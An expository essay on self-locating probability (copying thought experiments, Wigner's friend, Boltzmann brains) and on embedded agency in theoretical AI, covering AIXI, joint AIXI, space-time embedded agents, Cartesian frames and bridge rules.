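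Before the experiment, Freya may want to know how likely she is to see green. In the slides *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller describes how we usually answer such questions. We find our own location in the world, model how the whole world will evolve, and read off the probabilities for what happens at our location. This doesn't work for Freya because she will have two locations after she is copied. Classical physics has one variable for what the copy in the blue room sees and another for what the copy in the green room sees, but none for what "Freya" sees. She could give green any probability from 0 to 1 without contradicting the predictions of classical physics.

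Experiments wouldn't help either. Suppose a second agent, Wigner, goes through the duplicating machine ten times without merging, and so does every copy of him. There are now $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ Wigners, with every possible record from ten blues to ten greens. The average fraction of blues is 1/2 if all the Wigners are weighted equally, but no one measured those weights.

Strictly, Elga's principle can't supply the missing probability, because it applies only when two indistinguishable individuals exist, and before the duplication there is only one Freya. The same problem arises in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, in which a measurement splits the world and everyone in it. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) discusses Lev Vaidman's view that observers are uncertain about where they are only after a split and before they look at the result. David Albert objected that this uncertainty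 comes "too late in the game". Jones and Müller suggest a way to use the uncertainty after the split to justify a probability before it. After the duplication, but before the copies open their eyes, each should give green a probability of 1/2. If Freya expects to become one of them, and both will agree on 1/2, she should adopt that figure before she is copied.

Whether she should expect to become *one* of them depends on what a person is. If both copies are the same person as the earlier Freya, they must also be the same person as each other, which seems false. Jones and Müller compare three responses:

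- Lewis held that a person is a whole history extended through space and time. Two people shared a body before the duplication, so even then Freya could wonder which of them she was.
- Theodore Sider holds that a person is a momentary stage, and that "I will wake up in the blue room" means that a suitably related later person will. That is true, and so is the same sentence about the green room, so neither leaves anything to be uncertain about.
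- Derek Parfit denied that there has to be a fact about which copy is Freya. In his view, what matters is psychological continuity, and both copies have it.

### Restriction A

Jones and Müller call the limit they found Restriction A. It applies to a theory if, for some experiment, the theory gives no joint probability distribution over all the agents' observations, even given a complete description of the experiment. More formally, the theory provides no probability space $(\Omega, \mathcal{F}, P)$ on which all these observations are random variables. A theory may be subject to the restriction only when combined with further assumptions.

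With a single agent, such as Freya, Restriction A means that the agent can't use the theory to get probabilities for its own future observations. With two or more agents, each may still be able to get such probabilities, but the probabilities don't fit together into a single distribution that covers everyone.

Restriction A is stronger than a difference of opinion. If a dealer has seen a card and a player hasn't, they assign different probabilities to the card being an ace, but one joint distribution still describes what they both see. Jones and Müller argue that the restriction can arise in an empirically complete theory only if no outsider can record all the relevant observations. Otherwise the outsider could repeat the experiment and collect the joint frequencies, which a complete theory would have to predict. In Freya's case, an outsider can record what each copy sees, but not which colour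 "she" saw.

### One coin and two probabilities

We could add Elga's principle to classical physics, so that Freya can at least assign a probability. Jones and Müller's second thought experiment shows that she may then disagree with someone who has the same information. Freya and Wigner fall asleep in a laboratory, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine multiplies Freya into $M$ copies. If it lands tails, there is still only one of her. The machine never copies Wigner. Everyone then wakes up and estimates the probability of tails, without being able to tell how many Freyas there are.

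Suppose first that there are $N$ such laboratories, each with its own coin and its own copies of Freya and Wigner, and that $N$ is large. About half the coins land tails, so there are about $N/2$ Freyas in tails laboratories and $MN/2$ in heads laboratories. There is one Wigner in each. If each agent is equally likely to be any of its copies,

$$P_F(\text{tails}) \approx \frac{N/2}{N/2 + MN/2} = \frac{1}{M+1}, \qquad P_W(\text{tails}) \approx \frac12.$$

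The difference affects how they should bet. Let $M = 2$, and suppose a bookmaker sells 66-cent tickets that pay a dollar if the local coin landed heads. If every Freya buys one, about $N$ of them gain 34 cents and $N/2$ lose 66 cents, for a total profit of about $0.01N$ dollars. If every Wigner buys one, they lose about $0.16N$ dollars in total.

Jones and Müller extend the result from many laboratories to one by assuming that irrelevant information should not change a prediction. Before the toss, someone tells one Freya that she is in laboratory 7. The procedure is the same everywhere, so this shouldn't affect what she expects to see. But she is now dealing with just one coin, so the answer $1/(M+1)$ must also hold for a single laboratory. In general, if outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and leads to $m_i$ copies of Freya, she should assign outcome $i$ a probability proportional to $m_i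 p_i$.

With $M = 999$, Freya is 99.9 per cent sure that the coin landed heads, while Wigner gives heads a probability of 1/2, even though they have the same information and use the same theory. This violates what Jones and Müller call probabilistic consistency, the principle that if I am certain that someone with my theory and my knowledge is pretty sure of something, I can be pretty sure of it too. Jones and Müller prove that this principle, Elga's principle and the assumption about irrelevant information can't all hold.

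It follows that Restriction A applies to Freya and Wigner together. Suppose there were a joint distribution $P$, with events $F_T$ and $W_T$ for Freya and Wigner seeing tails. There is only one coin, so $F_T$ happens exactly when $W_T$ does, and $P(F_T) = P(W_T)$. But $1/(M+1)$ equals $1/2$ only if $M = 1$.

Jones and Müller point out that the disagreement seems less paradoxical if we rephrase the question as "will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?" Freya and Wigner mean different people by "I", so Wigner has no obvious reason to adopt her answer. Someone who defends 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty could instead reject the assumption about irrelevant information. In a world with many laboratories and $M = 2$, about a third of all Freyas are in tails laboratories, so each should say 1/3. Once a Freya learns that she is in laboratory 7, she should say 1/2, because possible worlds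 in which coin 7 lands heads are no more likely than ones in which it lands tails. This keeps her in agreement with Wigner about the single coin, but she has to change her answer when she learns a laboratory number that seems irrelevant to it.

### Wigner's friend

Jones and Müller base their examples on a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner introduced in 1961. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a quantum system and sees a definite result. Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory as a quantum system and describes it as in a superposition of the possible results. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, notes that the two descriptions differ but don't immediately contradict each other about what the friend saw. According to Jones and Müller, Restriction A does not apply here, since the friend can come out and tell Wigner the result.

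It does apply to an extended version by Bong and colleagues (2020), in which someone outside the laboratory can undo the measurement. Charlie is in a sealed laboratory and Bob is far away, and each holds one of a pair of entangled particles. Charlie measures his particle. Alice, who is outside his laboratory, then either asks him for the result and takes it as her own, or reverses his measurement, which erases his record of it, and measures the particle in a different way. Bob also chooses between different measurements.

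Suppose that every observed event is a single event and not relative to an observer, that distant choices don't affect local results, and that the choices of measurement are free. Together, these assumptions limit how strongly Alice's and Bob's results can be correlated. Quantum theory predicts correlations beyond this limit. So if we keep the assumptions about distant influence and free choice, there must be at least one combination of measurements for which no joint distribution covers all the agents' results. Bong and colleagues observed such correlations in an experiment that used the path of a single photon as the friend, though a photon is not an agent in the usual sense.

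Charlie's predicament is similar to Freya's. Each makes an observation in a closed laboratory, and someone then reverses the process and erases the memory. But quantum theory gives Charlie probabilities for his own result before the reversal, and a problem arises only when we try to combine his result with everyone else's. Classical physics doesn't give Freya probabilities even for her own observation.

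The quantum result is also much stronger, because any future theory that predicts the same correlations must either be subject to Restriction A or give up one of the other two assumptions. Jones and Müller don't claim anything similar about duplication, where a future theory might add the missing variable. Adrian Kent, whose work they discuss, denies that duplication threatens the absoluteness of observations. On his view, two Charlies get two results, both definite. This seems a fair reading of Freya's case too, but she can't work out from it which colour to expect.

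Jones and Müller expect the classical experiments to become possible much sooner than the quantum version. The classical experiments would need a mind simulated on an ordinary computer, where copying it would take relatively few extra resources. The quantum version would need a mind running on a quantum computer, whose error-corrected operations they estimate to be about ten million times slower.

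### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists face a version of Freya's question that involves no copying machine. Some models predict that the universe will last so long in a warm, disordered state that particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a "Boltzmann brain", a brain with false memories of an ordinary life. In some of these models, Boltzmann brains greatly outnumber ordinary observers, and many are in exactly the same state as the brain of a given person on Earth.

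One common argument against such models is that, if they were true, I would probably be a Boltzmann brain, and I am not. Another is that the models undermine themselves. A Boltzmann brain's memories of physics experiments are false, so anyone who concludes that they are probably a Boltzmann brain loses their reason to believe the model.

Jones and Müller restate the shared premise in terms of observations. If Freya lives in such a universe, she should expect to soon see something that only a Boltzmann brain would see, such as disordered thermal radiation in place of the normal radiation from the early universe. Suppose that $M$ of the $N$ individuals in Freya's present state are Boltzmann brains. A complete description of the universe has $N$ variables for what they will see next, but none for what "I" will see. To get a probability of $M/N$, we need to add something like Elga's principle,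 which gives no answer if there are infinitely many copies. Other rules give different results. Müller has proposed one that favours observations that continue the patterns in an agent's past data, and it implies that Freya should expect to keep seeing a normal sky.

So the models may still be wrong, but we can't reject them on these grounds without first choosing a rule that physics doesn't supply.

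### Does the question have an answer?

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that reason doesn't require any particular choice. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's location. If I wake up without an alarm and don't know the time, I am considering possible worlds that differ in when I woke up. Biological processes determined which of these worlds is actual, and my credences should reflect what I know about those processes. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Uncertainty is purely self-locating if all the possibilities are in the same world, as they are for Dr Evil and Dup. No physical process put the reader of the message into one body rather than the other, so there is nothing for his credences to reflect.

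A commenter on Lopez's essay illustrated the difference with robots. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin to place a robot in a green room with 99 per cent probability and a red room otherwise. If the robot sees red, the coin toss explains why. Now suppose someone instead makes 99 copies of the robot in green rooms and one in a red room. Nothing explains why *this* robot sees red, beyond the fact that it does. The commenter concluded that no consistent probabilities exist in the second case. Adlam is more permissive and allows any probabilities that are consistent with each other.

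This distinction also affects Elga's coin argument. Before the reader gets the extra information, he wouldn't know who he was even if he knew which world he was in. Afterwards, only one possibility remains in the heads world and one in the tails world, so his uncertainty is superficial. Adlam agrees that his credence in heads should then equal its ordinary chance, but she denies that this shows how he should have divided his credence between Dr Evil and Dup beforehand.

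The main reply to her is that an agent with the wrong credences will lose money. Adlam answers with an example adapted from Albert. Someone makes five copies of her, destroys the original, and assigns the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year they lie in a coma, receiving food in proportion to their numbers, so they end up with very different masses. On waking, each bets on its own number. If she cares equally about all five, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If she cares about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10. In general, if she gives copy $i$ a weight $c_i$, the best credences for her purposes are

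$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

The weights already determine the credences, so the agent has nothing left to learn by experiment. By contrast, a gambler who has decided to maximize her winnings still needs to find out whether an ordinary coin is fair. Adlam concludes that purely self-locating credences only express how much an agent cares about each individual it might be. For instance, we could give Boltzmann brains no weight because they wouldn't survive long enough to enjoy their winnings.

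Adlam's view explains why the payments in the copying puzzle seemed pointless. If the robot cares equally about the three final robots and about nothing else, all four procedures are worth the same to it. In Sleeping Beauty, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty, Adlam favours the "double halfer" position. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and stays at 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday, because learning where she is within a world shouldn't change her view of which world is actual.

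This view permits some very strange beliefs. Suppose I know that exactly one of a thousand people with my present experiences is a computer simulation. Adlam holds that I need not be nearly certain that I am not the simulation, although I could be certain if there were no simulation. Many people will find the principle of indifference more plausible. Adlam attributes our intuitions to everyday cases, such as not knowing the time, in which a physical process does determine where we are.

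Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, objects to the more general idea that there is nothing to ask. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run a simulation of him after his death. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a convinced physicalist, calls this "a non-question", because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later. Interviewing the simulated person wouldn't settle the question, since either way he would say that he had just woken up from his deathbed.

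Müller agrees that no fact about the world answers the patient's question, but he thinks the doctor's reply leaves the patient without guidance in a situation that people may face within the next century. Adlam's account offers some guidance, because the patient can decide how much he values the simulated person's life and whether that is worth the company's fee, but he still wouldn't know what to expect when he closes his eyes. Müller wants laws that would give the patient a probability for this, and they would have to be added to present physics.

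## An agent that models the world as if from outside

Müller's dying patient doesn't know what to expect because he is part of the world that physics describes. This problem doesn't arise for AIXI, an idealized learning agent, because its definition places it outside the world it learns about. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and much of the later work on embedded agents starts from what his definition leaves out.

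### How AIXI works

AIXI considers every program that could be its environment. Each program reads the agent's actions as input and prints percepts as output. Before any evidence arrives, a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 for predicting sequences of symbols. It quantifies the idea that simpler explanations are more likely.

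The agent then runs each program on the actions it has taken and discards those whose output differs from the percepts it received. To predict what will follow a new action, it gives that action to the remaining programs and, for each possible percept, adds up the weights of the programs that print it. Random environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

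Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some last step $m$. Written in one line, its choice at step $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $U$ is a computer that can run any program and $r_k$ is the reward in percept $e_k$. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that fit a complete history. The other sums average over percepts, which the agent doesn't control, and the maxima select actions, which it does.

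Suppose a robot tries one of two doors at each step and gets a reward of 1 whenever it finds the charger. To keep the sums short, suppose that there are only two programs. "The charger is always on the left" is 2 bits long, and "the charger is always on the right" is 3 bits long. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 once we rescale them to add up to 1. With two steps to go, the values of the two first moves are

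$$\text{left: } \tfrac23(1+1)+\tfrac13(0+1)=\tfrac53, \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac13(1+1)+\tfrac23(0+1)=\tfrac43.$$

The second reward is always 1, because the first percept shows where the charger is and the robot then goes there. So the robot tries the left door first.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the main result about AIXI, that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. This average is the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem that is completely and essentially uniquely defined.

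Later work qualified both points. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that no general theorem can show AIXI's success to be independent of the choice of language. With a badly chosen language, AIXI may fail even at simple tasks. It also learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes. AIXI is incomputable. A program could approximate its choice more and more closely, but none can compute it exactly in every case.

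### Actions that no hypothesis predicts

AIXI revises its beliefs in a way that treats actions and percepts very differently. If $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, its weight after a history is

$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) \propto w_\nu\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that we rescale the weights to add up to 1. The actions appear only after the bar. An environment gains weight by predicting percepts well, but it can't gain or lose weight by predicting actions, because it doesn't predict them. When the robot goes left, it learns from what it finds behind the door but nothing from the fact that it went left.

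This is reasonable for Alexei with his video game, because no fact about the game explains why he presses a button, but it is less reasonable for a robot whose circuits are in the building. AIXI's hypotheses can include a robot body, and even a computer inside that body, but none of them can describe that computer as the source of AIXI's actions, because every hypothesis takes those actions as input from outside.

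Adding another program to the list, however detailed, wouldn't fix this either. All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

Because the formula also takes a maximum at every future step, AIXI plans as if it will still be there at each one, calculating correctly and carrying out the best action. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future decisions instead of predicting them.

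### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem* quotes a more vivid version of the objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He claimed that AIXI and a computable variant of it will eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity, because neither can represent an outside event changing its own computations.

According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter suggested as a remedy that a human could watch the agent and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. A punishment after the anvil has fallen comes too late. An earlier one can work, but it teaches the agent only that low rewards follow lifting anvils. The agent still has no reason to think that damage to its body could corrupt its memory, so the human has to anticipate each new kind of danger.

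It would be wrong, however, to say that AIXI can't represent its own death at all. Some programs in its list print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability of death:

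$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and stops acting. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing its expected reward acts exactly as if death were a state it could never leave and in which every reward was 0.

An agent that already knows its true environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are positive, because death is then the worst possible outcome. If we subtract a constant from every reward so that they are all negative, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it, even though subtracting a constant usually makes no difference to what an agent does.

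AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can only learn from the steps it survives. Suppose each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and the agent initially gives equal weight to this hypothesis and to an otherwise identical one with no risk. After $n$ steps, the ratio of the first weight to the second is $0.9^n$. After 50 steps it is about 0.005, so the agent is more than 99 per cent sure that it is safe. An engineer who started a thousand such agents would find about five still running, each equally confident. More generally, Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually takes falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk.

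AIXI can still believe that a different action would kill it. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an agent that always takes the safe action gets no evidence that jumping is safe. It becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving.

Yudkowsky's prediction doesn't follow from AIXI's definition alone. AIXI has hypotheses in which its percepts stop after an anvil falls, and it may give them enough weight to leave the anvil alone. But it can't learn to avoid the anvil the way a person would, by learning that a certain computer produces its decisions and that anvils break computers.

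Wyeth and Hutter have proposed a variant, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI", that might do better. At every step, it recomputes what it would have chosen at each earlier point and uses those choices in place of the actions that occurred. If radiation turned "left" into "right", the variant attributes the switch to its environment. It can then learn which physical events interfere with its actions, and may treat an anvil as a permanent case of such interference. The variant still doesn't represent its own calculation as a physical process.

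### One prior over actions and percepts

A more direct repair is to have the hypotheses predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. For this we could use Solomonoff's original method, which predicts a single sequence of symbols. Each hypothesis then describes a universe and not just an environment. Wyeth recalls that when he first had this idea, he was convinced he had brilliantly solved the problem.

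Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It chooses its actions in the same way as AIXI, by looking for the plan with the highest expected reward. But when it considers an action, it first updates its beliefs on the supposition that it takes that action. If universe $\lambda_i$ has prior weight $w_i$, its new weight is

$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\lambda_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\lambda_j(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

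Universes in which the agent was likely to take this action now count for more. This makes joint AIXI an evidential agent.

Suppose there are two universes, each with a prior weight of 1/2. In the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. In the second, it goes left with probability 0.1 and gets nothing whatever it does. Going left then raises the weight of the first universe to

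$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9,$$

and going right lowers it to 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore expects a reward of 0.9 if it goes left and 0.1 if it goes right, so it goes left. AIXI would expect 0.5 either way.

Joint AIXI still prefers the left door if a doorkeeper charges 0.5 to use it, since $0.9-0.5=0.4$ is more than 0.1. But apart from the fee, the reward in each universe doesn't depend on the action, so the agent gains only a better forecast by paying it.

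The forecast is also unreliable. In both universes the agent picks a door at random, but the real agent goes left because of the calculation we have just done. If it does the same calculation in both universes, it goes left in both, so its choice is not evidence of which one it is in. Its hypotheses don't include the true process that generates its actions. Joint AIXI has this problem in general, because its hypotheses are easier to compute than the choices it makes by searching through them. Adding a device called a reflective oracle can put the agent and its hypotheses at the same level of computability.

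The link between the agent's habits and its rewards comes from the prior. Suppose instead that the prior gives a weight of 1/4 to each of four universes, one for every combination of a left-going or right-going agent and a rewarding or non-rewarding world. Going left makes it more likely that the agent is a left-going one, but the probability of a reward stays at 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter prove a general version of this. If the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent, the joint hypotheses give the same predictions for percepts as AIXI, up to a constant factor in the probabilities. Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy, makes this independence assumption.

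Dropping the assumption can be useful. Wyeth expects learning from one's own actions to matter in games between copies.

An agent that plans ahead could also update on the actions it intends to take later, not just on its next action. If it planned to go left twice, it could give the first universe a weight of $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.99, before moving. When Joint AIXI predicts the next percept, however, it considers only the actions up to that point, which Wyeth and Hutter concede is somewhat short-sighted.

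### An environment that echoes the action

Wyeth and Hutter next ask whether joint AIXI can learn a very simple environment. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward equals the number it chose. A person would notice this within a few steps.

AIXI learns it too, whatever actions it takes. One of its hypotheses is a program that copies its input, with some fixed prior weight $c$. Since this program always predicts correctly, AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of percepts never falls below $c$. That probability is the product of the probabilities AIXI gives to each percept in turn. If these kept dropping to, say, 0.9, the product would eventually fall below $c$, so they must approach 1.

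The argument fails for joint AIXI because a universe must also assign probabilities to the actions, so "copy the input" is no longer a complete hypothesis. For example, a universe might toss a fair coin for each action and then copy the result as the percept. This universe predicts every percept correctly but gives each action a probability of only 1/2, so its weight can fall below that of universes that predict actions better and percepts worse.

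Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that this can fail badly. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the next echo keeps falling below a fixed level less than 1, however many times the environment has already echoed its action. So the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts goes to zero.

They also show that a small change, normalization, removes the failure. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1 because some hypotheses stop printing. Normalization divides each probability by their total. For example, if the correct symbol has probability 0.6 and the wrong one has 0, normalization raises the correct symbol's probability to 1. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes,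 provided the interaction never ends.

Because normalization repairs the original failure, joint AIXI must eventually give almost no probability to the wrong reward. The missing probability goes to the possibility that no further percept will arrive. Under Martin and colleagues' interpretation, joint AIXI has learned what the environment does but keeps expecting to die.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalization also works for environments that involve chance, but they don't know. Their negative theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in practice, because it assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. A computable sequence of actions wouldn't cause the failure, so if joint AIXI settled on choosing 1 forever, it would learn the echo. But its choices might not be computable, and nobody has proved that it would avoid the harmful sequences or that it would learn to act well in ordinary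 environments. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Wyeth and Hutter present joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong, not as a good design.

An agent can also keep hypotheses about the whole history but update only on percepts. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, adopts this rule, treating the agent's actions as interventions rather than evidence. Under this rule, going left in the example with two universes would leave both weights at 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a mixture with the same kind of rule and prove that it always gives percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives them. It therefore learns the echo, whatever actions the agent takes. But the agent again learns nothing from its own choices, and learning from them was one of the main reasons for predicting them.

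### An agent that is only bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go much further and remove the separate agent altogether. They do this in two stages.

In the first, the environment can read and change the agent's code and memory, but a separate, unlimited computer still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment decides what that version will be. The model can now easily represent a technician who rewrites the robot's program.

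No agent can do well in every such environment. For each agent, there is an environment that recognizes its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

In the second stage, the separate computer disappears and the environment runs the agent. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape just like its others. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at step $t$, and let $\rho$ be the rule that gives the probability of each new state of the tape. The value of a history is

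$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $u$ measures how good the history is and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of step $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maximum over actions. The only maximum is over the first state of the tape, $\pi_1$, which may be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. Once someone has written those bits, the world does the rest.

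For example, suppose the world is the Game of Life and the agent starts as a square of cells. The utility is 1 for as long as a particular pattern in the agent, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. It may need to detect gliders and respond to them, but it doesn't have to represent the utility or itself.

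This also avoids a problem of self-reference. When an embedded agent calculates the effects of its actions, the calculation is itself a physical process with effects. Orseau and Ring score every possible initial program by how well things turn out, so they don't need to specify how the agent should handle this. The highest-scoring program handles self-reference in whatever way works best.

But someone has to do the scoring. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. The designer now takes the outside view instead of the agent. The designer must also know $\rho$, the laws of the whole world, or estimate them well, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we have little insight into them.

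Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the model makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their worry seems reasonable, since the model defines the best program but gives little idea of how such a program would reason. However, the model does allow for everything that AIXI leaves out, including damage, outside interference and limited computing time.

It also makes it hard to find the agent after the first step. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the agent's cells may mix with those around them. Orseau and Ring conclude that the agent's boundary may quickly blur or disappear, and that it might be better to think of $\pi_t$ as a window onto the part of the world that is relevant to the utility.

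### Cutting one world in several ways

If the world has no built-in boundary around the agent, we can choose where to draw one and ask what follows. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a mathematical framework for this. A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of acts open to the agent, $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from act $a$ in state $e$.

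Take the robot at the two doors, and let the building's owner decide where to put the charger. There are four possible worlds.

| | Charger on the left | Charger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes left** | $w_1$: charged | $w_2$: stranded |
| **Robot goes right** | $w_3$: stranded | $w_4$: charged |

The table treats the robot as the agent and the owner as part of the environment. We can also divide the same four worlds into agent and environment in other ways.

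| Agent | Agent's options | States of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Go left, go right | Charger left, charger right |
| Owner | Charger left, charger right | Robot goes left, robot goes right |
| Robot and owner as a team | All four combinations | Only one |
| Nobody | Only one | All four combinations |

Making the owner the agent swaps the rows and columns, which Garrabrant and colleagues call taking the dual. The team can guarantee that the robot gets charged by choosing $w_1$ or $w_4$, although neither member can guarantee it alone. If nobody is the agent, the robot's move is a fact about the environment, as it is for the engineer upstairs.

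We can also compare agents with different abilities. Suppose the robot can look through a window before it chooses. It still has the options "always left" and "always right", but it can also go wherever the charger is or wherever it isn't. This frame has four rows and two columns. A pair of functions $(g,h)$ connects the original frame to it. The function $g$ matches each old act with a new one, such as "left" with "always left", while $h$ matches each state $f$ of the new environment with a state of the old one. The pair is called a morphism if the resulting worlds agree:

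$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f,$$

where $\star$ is the new frame's version of $\cdot$. Commitments work in a similar way. A robot that has committed itself to the left door has only the top row of the original table, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as a subagent of the robot that could still choose.

The framework also shows when a choice makes no difference. In the example of the two universes that ignore the action, if worlds are distinguished only by whether the agent gets paid, "left" and "right" have identical rows, with a payment in the first column and none in the second. Garrabrant and colleagues merge duplicate rows, which leaves the agent with a single option. Joint AIXI still prefers left, because it lets the choice of row change the probabilities of the columns. A frame contains no probabilities, so it can't show whether that is a mistake.

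A frame also cannot explain where the agent's options come from, because it starts from the assumption that the agent can freely choose any row. But if program A always goes left, the laws of the building rule out $w_3$ and $w_4$, and only the top row describes anything that can happen. Someone who draws the table with two rows has already assumed that it makes sense to ask what would happen if program A went right.

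## Finding oneself in a physical theory

To define a Cartesian frame, someone must decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, but the laws of physics don't specify this boundary. If an agent's hypotheses are objective theories about particles or cells on a grid, it can't use them to predict its percepts until it has worked out which part of the physical system is itself and which physical states correspond to those percepts.

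A bridge rule is a hypothesis that links physical states to the agent's own percepts and computations. Demski and Garrabrant use "naturalized induction" for the wider problem of learning world-models that include the learner.

### Cai and the nine tiles

Rob Bensinger of MIRI illustrates the problem with a toy reasoner called Cai, which has to predict the next four colours in a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta:

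CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai supposes it lives in a closed world of nine tiles, arranged three by three. Each tile is white, grey or black, and only tiles that share an edge affect each other. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle, and each group of four colours to be its view of the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far.

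| | Simple bridge | Simple physics |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridge rule** | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that grey looks cyan in the north |
| **Physics** | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but some white tiles turn black and some black tiles turn white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
| **Grey tiles now** | North-east corner | North-east and north-west corners |
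| **Next colours** | CYCM | CMCM |

The two hypotheses differ over the cyan that Cai saw in the north in the third group. On the simple-bridge hypothesis, the northern tile was black. On the simple-physics hypothesis, it was grey and only looked cyan, and its grey then spread to the north-west corner, which Cai can't see. The western tile is next to that corner and will turn grey too, so on this hypothesis Cai should expect magenta in the west. The next four colours will therefore rule out at least one of the hypotheses. Until then, Cai has to weigh the complicated physics of the first against the complicated bridge of the second.

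Cai must penalize complexity in both its physical hypotheses and its bridge rules. If it didn't penalize complex bridge rules, it could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some elaborate experience. If it accepted only the simplest bridge rules, it would conclude that the world consists of things shaped like its own percepts. A designer could permanently build in one bridge rule, but Cai could then never correct it if the designer was wrong or someone replaced its hardware.

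In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls bridge rules extremely awkward but doubts that a reasoner can do without them. Cai needs one process that takes in colours and another that holds expectations. Without a bridge between the two, Cai would collect data and discard all of it. The only possible exception Bensinger knew of was updateless decision theory, in which the agent doesn't revise hypotheses, and he said he didn't understand it well enough to judge.

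### What bridge rules cost

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory without bridge rules. Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) covers the problems that led to it.

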